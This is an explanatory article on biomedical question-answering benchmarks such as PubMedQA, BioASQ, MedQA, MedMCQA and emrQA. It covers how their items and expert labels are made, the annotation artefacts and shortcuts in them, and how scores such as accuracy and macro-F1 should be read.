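# Biomedical Question Answering Benchmarks and the Artefacts in Their Expert Labels

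## What is a biomedical question answering benchmark?

A biomedical question answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions about medicine or biology that researchers use to compare computer systems. Experts settle the answer to each question in advance, and a system's score depends on how many of its answers match theirs. The systems of most interest today are large language models ("models" for short), which are programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of existing text.

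The practical motive for biomedical question answering is that medical knowledge is slow to search. *Biomedical Question Answering*, a survey by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), cites a finding that an expert with a search engine takes four hours to answer complex medical queries. A program that answered directly would save much of that time, but a hospital would want to know how often it is right before using it.

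Benchmarks differ mainly in where their questions come from. The questions in PubMedQA and BioASQ are about published research, and PubMedQA uses abstracts from PubMed, a search engine for biomedical papers. MedQA reuses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing board exams, and MedMCQA reuses them from Indian medical entrance exams. The questions in emrQA are based on clinical notes. A typical one is whether a patient has ever had an abnormal body mass index, and the answer is in that patient's record. Other collections are written for the general public, such as MedQuAD, which contains frequently asked questions and their expert-checked answers from trusted medical websites.

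*Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026), a review of attempts to build a large medical vocabulary into models, separates closed-form benchmarks, where the system picks from a fixed set of answers, from open-form ones, where it writes its own. PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) and the exam datasets are closed-form, which makes scoring trivial but also gives a guesser a real chance of being right.

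### The parts of one item

An item is one question in the test, together with any text supplied with it and the recorded answer. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its dataset with a four-part item about statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often follows heart surgery.

The *question* is the title of a surgical paper, Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou's *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* (2011).

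The *context* is the paper's abstract without its conclusion. The surgeons looked back at 221 patients who had bypass operations at their hospital between 2004 and 2007. They excluded 14 who already had atrial fibrillation and 4 who also had valve surgery. Of the remaining 203, 77 had been on statins before the operation and 126 had not. After the operation, 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others developed atrial fibrillation (p = 0.005). If the two groups had the same risk, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 200 such studies.

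The *long answer* is the conclusion that the dataset's builders removed from the abstract. In this example, it is a single sentence in which the surgeons write that statin therapy before the operation "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation afterwards. In the standard test, the model's input does not include the long answer.

The *label* is "yes". Researchers call the recorded answer the gold label and score models against it. The intended way for a model to reach "yes" is to find the two percentages, identify the lower one as the statin group's, and check that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

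The gold label reflects only what one paper found. Jin and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, almost any research question deserves a "maybe", because the answer will always change under some conditions. To keep the task from becoming trivial, they label a question "yes" when the experiments and results in that paper indicate it. They reserve "maybe" for papers where the answer holds under some conditions but not others, or for only some of the treatments in the question.

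The wider evidence on statins points the other way. Zheng, Jayaram and colleagues, in *Perioperative Rosuvastatin in Cardiac Surgery*, randomly assigned 1,922 heart-surgery patients to a statin or a placebo, and atrial fibrillation developed in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group. *C-reactive protein in cardiovascular disease*, a review article, reports that early pooled analyses found a benefit, but later ones restricted to trials at low risk of bias did not confirm it. A cardiologist who answered the PubMedQA item from knowledge of this literature might reasonably say "no" and would be marked wrong, because the item tests whether someone can read the abstract, not whether statins work.

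### Training, validation and test sets

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces machine learning to the simple practice of splitting the data. The program adjusts itself on the training set until its answers fit the recorded ones. Researchers then measure it on the test set, which it has not seen. Without the split, a program could get a perfect score by memorising every training item. Researchers usually also keep a validation set for choosing among versions of a program, so that they do not use the test set for those choices.

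PubMedQA has 1,000 items with expert labels. Jin and colleagues randomly chose 500 as the test set and used the other 500 for training and validation, with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided these 500 into ten groups of 50. In each round they trained on nine groups, or 450 items, and validated on the tenth, until every group had been used once for validation.

Few people now train a model on those 450 questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave the 500 test questions to fourteen already trained models, all with the same instructions. The relevant training set is then whatever text the models' developers collected, much of it from the internet, where the benchmark's questions are also public.

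A thousand items is tiny by the standards of machine learning, because expert labelling is expensive. Judging whether an abstract supports a claim about atrial fibrillation takes medical training, and PubMedQA's two annotators (the people who assign labels) were both candidates for a medical degree. In their survey, Jin, Yuan and colleagues call large-scale annotation in this field "prohibitively expensive" and put the expert-labelled datasets at hundreds to a few thousand items. Writing questions from scratch also takes a lot of specialist time. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, cite an estimate of 20 to 60 minutes for one good multiple-choice question. At that rate, a thousand questions would take about 330 to 1,000 hours. Builders of larger datasets reuse existing questions, as MedMCQA does with its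 194,000 exam questions, or generate labels automatically.

Scores on small test sets are imprecise. On 500 questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on PubMedQA scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, a difference of 34 questions between the best and the worst.

### Accuracy, the majority baseline and macro-F1

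Accuracy is the share of items a system answers correctly. It is the figure most people quote, but it means little unless one knows what a system with no ability could score. Guessing at random among PubMedQA's three possible answers would score about 33%. Always answering "yes" scores higher because the labels are uneven, with 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". A program that does this without reading the question or the abstract gets 276 of the 500 test items right, or 55.2%. The score from always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline, and any other accuracy on the dataset should be compared with it.

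Macro-F1 is a second measure, designed so that the trick stops paying. It starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true "yes" items that the system finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

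The program that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 on "yes", because it misses no "yes" items, and a precision of 0.552, because "yes" is correct for 55.2% of items. Its F1 for "yes" is therefore 2(0.552)/(1.552) = 0.711. Its F1 for "no" and "maybe" is 0 by convention, because it never gives either answer.

| Label | Share of items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 55.2% | 0.552 | 1 | 0.711 |
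| no | 33.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| maybe | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 0.711, 0 and 0 is 0.237, so the same program that had 55.2% accuracy has a macro-F1 of 23.7%.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank systems differently. One of the simplest programs that Jin and colleagues trained used only word statistics from the question and the abstract. Its accuracy was 53.9%, slightly worse than always answering "yes", but its macro-F1 was 36.1%, well above the 23.7% for always answering "yes". It got some of the "no" or "maybe" items right but got some "yes" items wrong. The program is the better of the two if one cares about the rarer answers, as one usually does in medicine, where a "no" can mean that a treatment failed.

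Macro-F1 also has a weakness. "Maybe" items make up about a ninth of the dataset but a third of the score, so a handful of them can change it noticeably. It is sensible to report both accuracy and macro-F1, as PubMedQA does.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

Always answering "yes" is the crudest way to score without reading. Exam writers have long known about subtler ways, and the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) lists several in its guide for question writers. One works when the correct option stands out from the rest. The guide's example asks what "secondary gain" is and offers four options, of which the correct one is the longest and the only one with two parts. NBME explains that writers tend to compose the correct answer first and give it more care than the wrong ones, and that since many of them are teachers, they pad it with caveats and teaching material. Rush and colleagues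 found this flaw in 347 of 1,682 multiple-choice questions, about one in five, from a year of exams for third-year veterinary students at Kansas State University.

An *annotation artefact* is a regularity that comes from how people made a test and predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. For example, right answers may tend to be longer than wrong ones. A candidate who knows no medicine could then use a *shortcut*, such as always picking the longest option. Showing the candidate only the options, without the questions, is an example of a *partial-input baseline*. If the candidate still beats chance, the options must contain clues to the answers.

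The term "annotation artifacts" comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artefact does not make any single item wrong. The long answer about secondary gain is still the correct answer. The fault lies in the collection as a whole. Experts who inspect items one at a time will therefore miss it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, but a program that trains on thousands of items will pick it up.

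In the partial-input experiment that Feng and colleagues describe for models, the researcher chooses which part of each item to keep, deletes the rest from both the training set and the test set, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. Researchers skip the training step when they test finished models. For example, *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical questions about images, prompts such models with the answer options alone, or with the text and no image, and compares the scores with those on complete items.

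A high partial-input score shows that a dataset is at least partly solvable in a way its makers did not intend. A low score is much weaker evidence that it is not, because some giveaways appear only when the parts are read together. In an example from NBME's guide, a patient describes the world as "unreal", and the correct option is "derealization". The options alone give no reason to prefer that word, but someone who reads the whole item can match "real" in both words without knowing any psychiatry.

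Wang and colleagues note that a patient's age or sex may be a shortcut in one question and a necessary clinical fact in another, so a researcher has to say what reasoning a question was meant to require before calling any cue in it a shortcut.

Shortcuts matter because they tend to fail outside the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this shortcut. When researchers split data at random, any regularity in the training part also appears in the test part, so the shortcut works equally well in both.

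The same doubt applies to the statin item. A model might answer "yes" because it compared 16% with 33%, because it learned that "yes" is usually right, or because its training data included the surgeons' abstract and its conclusion, which have been free to read online for years. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that reasoning, recognising an answer and remembering a question all earn the same score but imply very different clinical ability. Their best model scored 81.6% on PubMedQA, 26 points above the program that only prints "yes", but that score alone does not show whether the model reasoned.

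## How was PubMedQA built?

PubMedQA was built from research articles whose titles are questions. For example, surgeons who studied statins put a question in their title, reported their data in the body of the abstract, and answered the question in the abstract's last sentence. Jin and colleagues found about 760,000 articles with question titles on PubMed, which listed more than 25 million articles at the time. A program could collect such articles and split them into question, evidence and answer without anyone having to write new text.

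### From article to item

The splitting is reliable only if the abstract is structured, meaning that it has headings such as "Methods", "Results" and "Conclusions". This format dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, it was meant to help health professionals choose clinically relevant and methodologically sound articles. Headings vary, but the library's 2015 list assigns each of 3,032 headings to one of five categories, one of which is "conclusions". A program can therefore find the conclusion by its heading, without interpreting the text.

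About 120,000 of the articles with question titles have structured abstracts. Jin and colleagues split each of these into a question, a context and a long answer, in the same way as the statin paper. In the 1,000 items they later labelled by hand, the question averages 14 words, the context 239 and the long answer 43.

The builders of many other datasets pay crowd workers to write questions about an existing text, and the workers' habits can leave artefacts. PubMedQA avoids that problem. Jin and colleagues argue that because the same researchers wrote both the title and the abstract, the context is sure to bear on the question, which makes the dataset "an ideal benchmark for testing scientific reasoning abilities". This is a good reason to think the context is relevant, but the items may still contain other artefacts. The researchers already knew their answer when they wrote the abstract,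 so hints of it may remain in the other sections after the last one is removed.

The builders could have asked models to write the missing conclusion, but decided against it because writing styles vary so much that the task would be extremely hard. Seven years later, *MedConclusion* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set models this task with 5.7 million structured abstracts, and its results show that the answers are also hard to score. A language model graded how close each generated conclusion came to the published one in meaning. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, got 73.2 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, got 70.5. The scores also shifted substantially with a different grader. One-word answers don't need this kind of grading, although they are much easier to guess than a paragraph.

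Choosing articles with question marks in their titles skews the dataset towards clinical research. *Do clinicians use more question marks?* (2015), a count of nearly a million PubMed titles from 2013, found question marks in 3.9% of clinical titles and 2.3% of the rest. Requiring a structured abstract probably adds to the skew, because that format was designed for clinicians. When Jin and colleagues compared their articles with the 200,000 most recent ones on PubMed, topics such as pregnancy outcomes, risk assessment and survival analysis were significantly more common in PubMedQA. Nearly all its items are about studies of people, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model reads research in other fields, such as molecular biology.

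### The labelling procedure

Jin and colleagues went through 2,173 question titles and rejected 1,091 (50.2%) because they didn't have yes-or-no answers. Some were open questions about what, why or how, and others offered a choice, like "Otolaryngology externships and the match: Productive or futile?" About half of the titles did suit a yes/no format, which is an unusually large share compared with the 1% that Jin and colleagues give for Natural Questions and the 6% for HotpotQA, two well-known general datasets.

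Two annotators then labelled the items by a fixed procedure:

1. Draw an article at random. If "yes", "no" or "maybe" cannot answer its title, discard it.
2. Annotator 1 reads the question, the context and the long answer, and picks a label.
3. Annotator 2 reads only the question and the context, and picks a label.
4. If the labels match, that label becomes the gold label. If they differ, the annotators discuss the item and settle on one.
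5. If they still cannot agree, discard the item.

They repeated this until they had 1,000 items.

The two annotators had different tasks. On the statin item, annotator 1 could read that the therapy "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation and answer "yes" without looking at the figures. Annotator 2 had to infer the answer from the 16% and the 33%, as a model must. The gold label is therefore closer to a one-word summary of the authors' conclusion than to two independent judgements of the evidence. If the authors overstated their results, annotator 1 would tend to repeat the overstatement, and only an objection from annotator 2 could keep it out of the label.

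The builders also scored annotator 2's answers against the final labels and used the result as their figure for human performance. The released data has separate fields for each annotator's answer and the final decision, so anyone can look up the items on which the two annotators disagreed.

Discarding unresolved items makes the labels cleaner but the test a little easier than real reading, because papers that two medically trained people cannot agree on are presumably among the hardest. The effect is probably small. If the annotators examined only the 2,173 titles, 1,082 passed the check for a yes-or-no answer and 1,000 ended up in the dataset, so at most 82 were dropped because of disagreement. The procedure cannot detect a mistake that both annotators make, which the builders thought might affect as few as 1% of items.

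### What "yes", "no" and "maybe" mean

Jin and colleagues based each label on the results of the one paper, because almost every research question, read strictly, deserves a "maybe", and a program that always answered "maybe" would then score close to 100%. For a question such as "Do patients benefit from drug X?", the label is "yes" if an outcome differs significantly between the patients who took the drug and the control group, even though there are always some patients who do not benefit. The label is "no" if there is no significant difference. "Maybe" is for answers that hold only under some conditions, or for only some of the treatments, diseases or observations that the question covers.

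PubMedQA's rule for questions with several parts departs from ordinary logic. Suppose the question in a title is whether diseases A, B and C all respond to a drug, and only A does. The logical answer is "no", and it would be "yes" if the question were whether at least one of them responds. Under the PubMedQA criteria, both questions get "maybe". The builders chose this rule deliberately, because ordinary logic would always give such questions a "yes" or "no" and the dataset would lose much of its uncertainty.

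The annotators used "maybe" to mean "it depends", not "the evidence is weak". A careful reader who answers "maybe" because a study was small or badly designed will therefore lose marks.

The other is that a "no" may mean either that a treatment failed or that the researchers studied too few patients to tell. If the statin study had had only 20 patients in each group, and 3 of those on statins and 7 of the others had developed atrial fibrillation, the rates (15% and 35%) would have been close to the real ones. But a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would have given a p-value of about 0.27, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the written criteria would have pointed to "no".

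Models tested on PubMedQA today may not be given these definitions. Jin and colleagues left each user to write the model's instructions. The instructions in Inspect Evals, a collection of test code from the UK government's AI Security Institute, present each item as a multiple-choice question "about medical knowledge given the context" and list the three options without explaining them. A model may get some "maybe" items wrong because its instructions don't define the word.

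### What the questions ask for

Jin and colleagues sorted 200 of the labelled items by question type to find out what kind of reasoning the dataset requires.

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does a factor influence an outcome? | 36.5% | Does ibuprofen increase perioperative blood loss during hip arthroplasty? |
| Is a therapy good or necessary? | 26.0% | Is external palliative radiotherapy for gallbladder carcinoma effective? |
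| Is a statement true? | 18.0% | Xanthogranulomatous cholecystitis: a premalignant condition? |
| Is a factor related to an outcome? | 18.0% | Can PRISM predict length of PICU stay? |

They also sorted the items by the reasoning needed to answer them. In 57.5%, the reader has to compare groups of patients, as in the statin item. With a sample of 200, that figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat more than half" is safer. A further 16.5% depend on statistics about subgroups, such as the share of patients with a lower socioeconomic status and how their health differed. In another 16.0%, the reader has to interpret figures about a single group.

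One PubMedQA item comes from a study with no control group and no p-value. Doctors describe eight babies, admitted to hospital over six years, who turned pale and limp when put into water and recovered within seconds of being taken out. The title asks whether this is a childhood form of water-induced urticaria, a kind of hives. The evidence consists of family histories of skin reactions, raised histamine (a chemical released in allergic reactions) in the two infants tested, and a follow-up of two to seven years. A reader has to judge whether these facts together fit the diagnosis, which is a very different task from comparing 16% and 33%.

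The most quoted result of the analysis is that 96.5% of the items require reasoning over quantitative content. The builders' breakdown suggests a more modest reading, because 96.5% is also the share of contexts that contain numbers. Of all the contexts, 75.5% have numbers with words that interpret them, 21.0% have numbers alone, and 3.5% have no numbers. Whether a reader has to use the numbers is less clear. In the statin abstract, the phrase "significantly lower" appears right next to the two percentages, so a reader who found it could skip the arithmetic.

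Items that give only numbers are a better test of quantitative reasoning. In one of them, the abstract reports 30-day mortality of 12.4% in patients under 70 and 22% in those over 70 (p < 0.001), with no interpretation. About one in five items are of this kind, or roughly 100 of the 500 test questions.

### The unlabelled and artificial sets

A thousand labelled items were too few to train the models of 2019, so Jin and colleagues added two much larger sets that needed no expert labelling. The table gives the sizes of all three sets, and the exact counts for the two larger ones come from Inspect Evals.

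| Set | Items | Yes | No | Maybe | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | 55.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% | Two annotators |
| Unlabelled | 61,249 | – | – | – | None |
| Artificial | 211,269 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0% | A rule about grammar |

The *unlabelled set* comes from the remaining articles with question titles and structured abstracts. A simple program, rather than a person, filtered these for questions that "yes", "no" or "maybe" could answer. It removed titles that began with a question word such as "what" or "how", or that asked the reader to choose between several things. Its decisions matched annotator 1's more than 93% of the time. It kept about half of the 120,000 articles, roughly the proportion that the annotators kept by hand.

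The *artificial set* comes from articles whose titles are statements. Jin and colleagues used a program that tags parts of speech to find titles with a noun phrase followed by a present-tense verb. They turned each title into a question by moving "is" or "are" to the front, or by adding "do" or "does". For example, they added "Do" and a question mark to "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" (an inherited heart condition). The label is "yes" because the verb "predict" is not negative.

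Another title states that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more ischaemia reperfusion injury. The program drops the "not", asks "Do liver grafts from selected older donors have significantly more ischaemia reperfusion injury?", and labels the item "no". The label depends on the title alone, and no person or program checks whether the results support it.

Nearly 93% of these labels are "yes", partly because scientific papers mostly report positive results. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* surveyed 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and found that 84% reported full or partial support for it.

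The choice of title probably selects even further for positive results. *Crafting Informative Titles in Medical Articles*, a guide by a researcher with 533 papers on PubMed, explains that a title written as a sentence typically uses the present tense and describes an established fact, which a single study can seldom provide. Some journals forbid such titles. Researchers who use one anyway are probably confident that they have found something.

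The grammatical rule also adds some "yes" labels, because it looks only for a negative verb. For example, it would turn the invented title "Vitamin C fails to prevent colds" into the question "Does vitamin C fail to prevent colds?" with the answer "yes", because "fails" is not negative in form. That answer is correct, but the "yes" means that vitamin C did not work. The rule can never produce a "maybe", because a verb is either negative or not.

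Researchers who put a question in their title seem to answer "yes" less often than those who don't. The answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the labelled set, compared with 92.8% of the artificial set. A model trained only on the artificial set would learn to answer "yes" far too often.

Published PubMedQA scores are comparable only if they come from the same test set. *Reason2Decide* (2025), which trained models to give reasons along with their decisions, used 70,000 artificial items for training and tested on 10,000 artificial items plus the 1,000 labelled ones. Always answering "yes" would get about 9,280 of the artificial items and 552 of the labelled ones right, or 89% of the total, but it scores only 55.2% on the standard test. An accuracy of 85% would therefore be excellent on the labelled items but worse than always answering "yes" on the mixture, and either result could be reported as "PubMedQA".

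### The two settings and the first models

Jin and colleagues defined two test settings, which mirror the two annotators' jobs. In the *reasoning-required* setting, a model gets the question and the context, and has to infer the answer from the results. This is the standard test, and a PubMedQA accuracy reported without naming a setting normally refers to it. In the *reasoning-free* setting, the model gets the question and the long answer, where the authors usually state the answer outright. Jin and colleagues used this setting mainly to produce more training data.

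The strongest model in the PubMedQA paper was BioBERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. It is a version of BERT, Google's general language model, trained further on PubMed abstracts and full-text biomedical articles. That text probably included many of the test abstracts, including their conclusions. When BioBERT learned the task from only the labelled items, 450 per training run, it reached an accuracy of 57.0%, which is nine more correct answers out of 500 than always answering "yes".

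The builders therefore trained it in phases, from the crudest labels to the best:

1. *Phase I.* BioBERT trained on the artificial set, with the question and the context as input.
2. *Phase II.* It trained on part of the unlabelled set, with labels that another model had supplied.
3. *Final phase.* It trained on the 450 expert-labelled items.

The labels for Phase II came from a separate copy of BioBERT that worked in the reasoning-free setting. This copy learned to answer questions from the conclusions, first on the artificial set and then on the labelled one, where it reached 80.8% accuracy. Jin and colleagues ran it on the unlabelled set and kept only its most confident answers, matching the proportions of "yes", "no" and "maybe" in the expert labels. The main model then trained on these items without seeing the conclusions, which it would not have at test time. The labels let it learn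 indirectly from tens of thousands of conclusions.

They also gave the model a side task during training, which was to predict the words in the long answer. A model trains by adjusting itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong it is. The total loss was

L = L_QA + β × L_BoW,

where L_QA is the loss for the yes/no/maybe answer, L_BoW is the loss for the word predictions ("BoW" stands for "bag of words", a list of words without their order), and β sets how much the side task counts. The word loss is

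L_BoW = −(1/N) Σ [bᵢ log b̂ᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − b̂ᵢ)].

Here N is the number of words in the vocabulary, bᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the long answer and 0 otherwise, and b̂ᵢ is the model's predicted probability that word i occurs. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words that occur and low ones to the rest. To do well, the model has to infer something about the paper's conclusion from the context.

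The table shows what each part of the training contributed.

| Training of BioBERT | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Labelled items only | 57.0% | 28.5% |
| Artificial, then labelled | 66.9% | 46.2% |
| Machine-labelled, then labelled | 66.1% | 50.8% |
| All three mixed together | 66.4% | 47.3% |
| All three in phases | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| All three in phases, with word prediction | 68.1% | 52.7% |

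Adding either large set produces most of the improvement. Using both, in phases, adds only about another point of accuracy. The machine-labelled items help macro-F1 more than the artificial ones, probably because they include "maybe" and have a realistic share of "no". Word prediction adds 0.4 points of accuracy, or about two questions. It improved 28 of the 40 results that Jin and colleagues compared across models and training schedules, so this small benefit is probably real.

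The best result was 68.1%, about ten points below the 78.0% that the builders measured for a single human. The older types of neural network that they trained in the same ways scored at most 63.7%. Current models score considerably higher without any training on these sets.

The artificial set produced a ten-point gain even though its labels record only whether a title has a negative verb. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that a large automatic dataset can partly make up for a shortage of expert labels when the two tasks have the same format. That reading is fair, but the scores don't show what BioBERT learned. It reached 96.5% accuracy on artificial items, against 92.8% for always answering "yes", so it could often predict from an abstract whether its title contained a "not". It might have done so by comparing the figures for each group, or by relying on words that authors tend to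 use when a result disappoints them.

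## Where else do expert-labelled questions come from?

PubMedQA uses the titles of papers as its questions. Other datasets use questions written by experts, copied from exams, generated from templates or derived from published reviews. These methods differ in who writes the question, whether the writer sees the evidence first, and who decides the answer.

| Dataset | Who writes the question? | Does the writer see the evidence first? | Who fixes the answer? |
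|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | The authors of a paper | Yes, it is their own study | Two annotators |
| BioASQ | A biomedical expert | No, the expert searches for it afterwards | The same expert |
| MedQA, MedMCQA | Exam writers | There is no source text | The exam's answer key |
| emrQA | Experts write templates and a program fills them in | The program takes the details from a patient's notes | People who annotated the notes for another purpose |
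| MedEvidence | Annotators with graduate training | Yes, they start from a review's conclusion | The authors of the review |

### BioASQ

BioASQ is a yearly competition that began in 2012. Biomedical researchers write new questions, and teams from universities and companies enter systems to answer them. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, describe how the experts prepare each item:

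1. Write a question that has come up in their own work.
2. Search PubMed for articles about it.
3. Select enough articles to answer the question, and mark every passage in the abstracts that helps to answer it (a "snippet").
4. Search again if the material is too thin, and discard the question if that fails.
5. Write an "exact" answer, such as "yes" or the name of a gene, and an "ideal" answer of one paragraph. Both have to rest on the snippets, not on the expert's own experience.

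Some questions need a yes or no answer, and others need a single name ("Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?"), a list of names or a short summary.

The expert writes the question before searching, so its wording is unlikely to be copied from the passage that answers it, but the expert may still have a good idea of the answer. *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering competition* (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the first edition: "Is miR-21 related to carcinogenesis?" A researcher who asks whether this small RNA molecule is related to cancer probably suspects that it is, and the gold answer is "yes".

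After the systems have answered, the experts grade the paragraph answers to their own questions and add relevant articles and snippets that the systems found and they had missed. The organisers had good reason to allow for such gaps, because when they gave some questions to a second expert, the two experts chose quite different articles and snippets (F1 below 50%), although their paragraph answers agreed closely. But the enriched material depends on which systems took part, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant article that neither the experts nor those systems found.

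The experts also avoid controversial questions and those without a clear answer in the literature, so the competition mostly tests settled knowledge. *BioASQ Synergy* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this may leave out. It describes a version of a sister task in which experts asked about COVID-19 before anyone knew whether the literature held an answer. After three runs, the experts judged that there was enough material to answer 56% of the 256 questions. A new disease is an extreme case, but doctors and researchers often have questions that nobody has settled.

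For years, BioASQ's experts supplied about 100 questions per batch, but the batches are now smaller. In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report 280 new questions in four batches of 80, 80, 60 and 60. This brings the total to 6,009, including 1,606 yes/no questions.

In 2026, the best systems answered every yes/no question correctly in all four batches when they had the experts' snippets. But each batch had only 11 to 21 such questions. A system that is right 76% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 11 out of 11, and teams made about 80 submissions per batch, so luck may have helped some of the winners. Questions that ask for a name were much harder. For these, systems submit a ranked list of names and earn 1 point if the correct name comes first, half a point if it comes second, and so on. The best average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, but these scores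 are preliminary and may rise as the experts add synonyms to the gold answers.

The systems were also worse at finding the right snippets than a year earlier. The best scores averaged 0.095, compared with 0.244 in the preliminary results for 2025. Nentidis and colleagues suggest this may be because 64% of the questions came from new experts, who had written none of the training questions. If so, earlier systems had partly learned the habits of particular experts, such as which passages they tend to mark.

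### Medical exams

The questions in MedQA and MedMCQA come from exams written to test doctors. An exam writer composes a question, one correct option and several wrong ones, and the answer key provides the label. Building the datasets only required collecting and cleaning these questions and answers.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from licensing exams and mock tests that were freely available online in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has 61,097 questions, 12,723 of them in English. Many describe a patient at length. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip, and his urine contains white blood cells but grows no bacteria in a standard culture. The correct answer is the bacterium that causes chlamydia, and the other options are the bacteria that cause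 tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus.

The item gives no explanation, so a model must either have learned that chlamydia often produces this pattern or look it up. Jin, Pan and colleagues supplied the text of 18 English medical textbooks for systems that could search. Two doctors checked 100 of the English questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them.

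The MedQA items are slightly easier than the exam questions they come from. To comply with fair-use law, the builders shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question, leaving four. Guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 20% on these questions, and in about a quarter of them the deleted option will have been the most tempting wrong answer.

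*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions, and its questions are shorter, averaging about 13 words. The 182,822 training questions come from mock exams and online practice tests by medical professionals. The 4,183 validation questions and 6,150 test questions come from two real entrance exams for postgraduate medical courses in India, NEET PG and AIIMS PG. The answer keys of online practice tests have probably been checked less than those of official exams, but most of them affect only the training set.

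MedMCQA excludes questions that depend on images or tables, along with any that contain certain words, such as "graph", "map" or "India". It is split by exam because the same exam tends to repeat similar questions from year to year. Its validation and test sets also leave out questions whose wording was more than 90% similar to another question's. MedQA was instead split at random after duplicates were removed. MedMCQA is still in use, for instance in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models.

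### emrQA

Questions about patients' records are harder to obtain, because the writers need medical training and the records are private. Pampari and colleagues built emrQA, published in 2018, from clinical notes that researchers had already annotated for a series of competitions, marking details such as drugs, doses and the relations between treatments and illnesses. Medical experts wrote question templates with gaps, and a program filled the gaps from the annotations. For example, when a note mentions hydrochlorothiazide, a template about the prescribed dose of a drug becomes "What was the dosage prescribed of hydrochlorothiazide?" The program then takes the line of the note that contains the annotated dose as the answer.

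This produced more than a million questions at little cost. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) examined the dataset, concentrating on the two subsets that make up 80% of it.

| Subset | Templates | Clinical notes | Questions | Questions per template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 80 | 261 | 222,957 | about 2,800 |
| Relation | 139 | 423 | 904,592 | about 6,500 |

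They first checked the answers. Two experts rated 50 answers from each subset on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.92 for Medication and 4.75 for Relation. The experts also marked what they thought each answer should be. Their version was identical to emrQA's for 92% of the Relation sample but only 26% of the Medication sample. The main cause of the mismatches was that many of the medication notes have line breaks in the middle of sentences, and the program copied whole lines. In one case, the right answer was "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl". The emrQA answer lacked the first four words and included an irrelevant statement that the patient had no fever.

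The questions were also easy. In 96% of the Medication sample and all of the Relation sample, the answer contained the key phrase of the question, such as the name of the drug. A program can often find the right line just by searching for that phrase.

Pampari and colleagues had estimated that 39% of the questions need medical knowledge. Yue and colleagues doubted this after examining 100 questions that DocReader, a standard reading program, got wrong. Only 2% of the errors might have come from a lack of outside knowledge. About 90% were due to the dataset itself, for instance because the program's answer contained the key information but began or ended in a different place from the recorded answer. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 2% is a share of errors and the 39% is a share of questions. DocReader may also have picked up some medical knowledge in training. Still,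 if more than a third of the questions had required knowledge that DocReader lacked, that lack should have caused more of the errors.

Yue and colleagues tested how much the questions repeat each other by training DocReader on random samples of them. It scored about as well with 20% of the Medication questions or 5% of the Relation questions as with the full training set.

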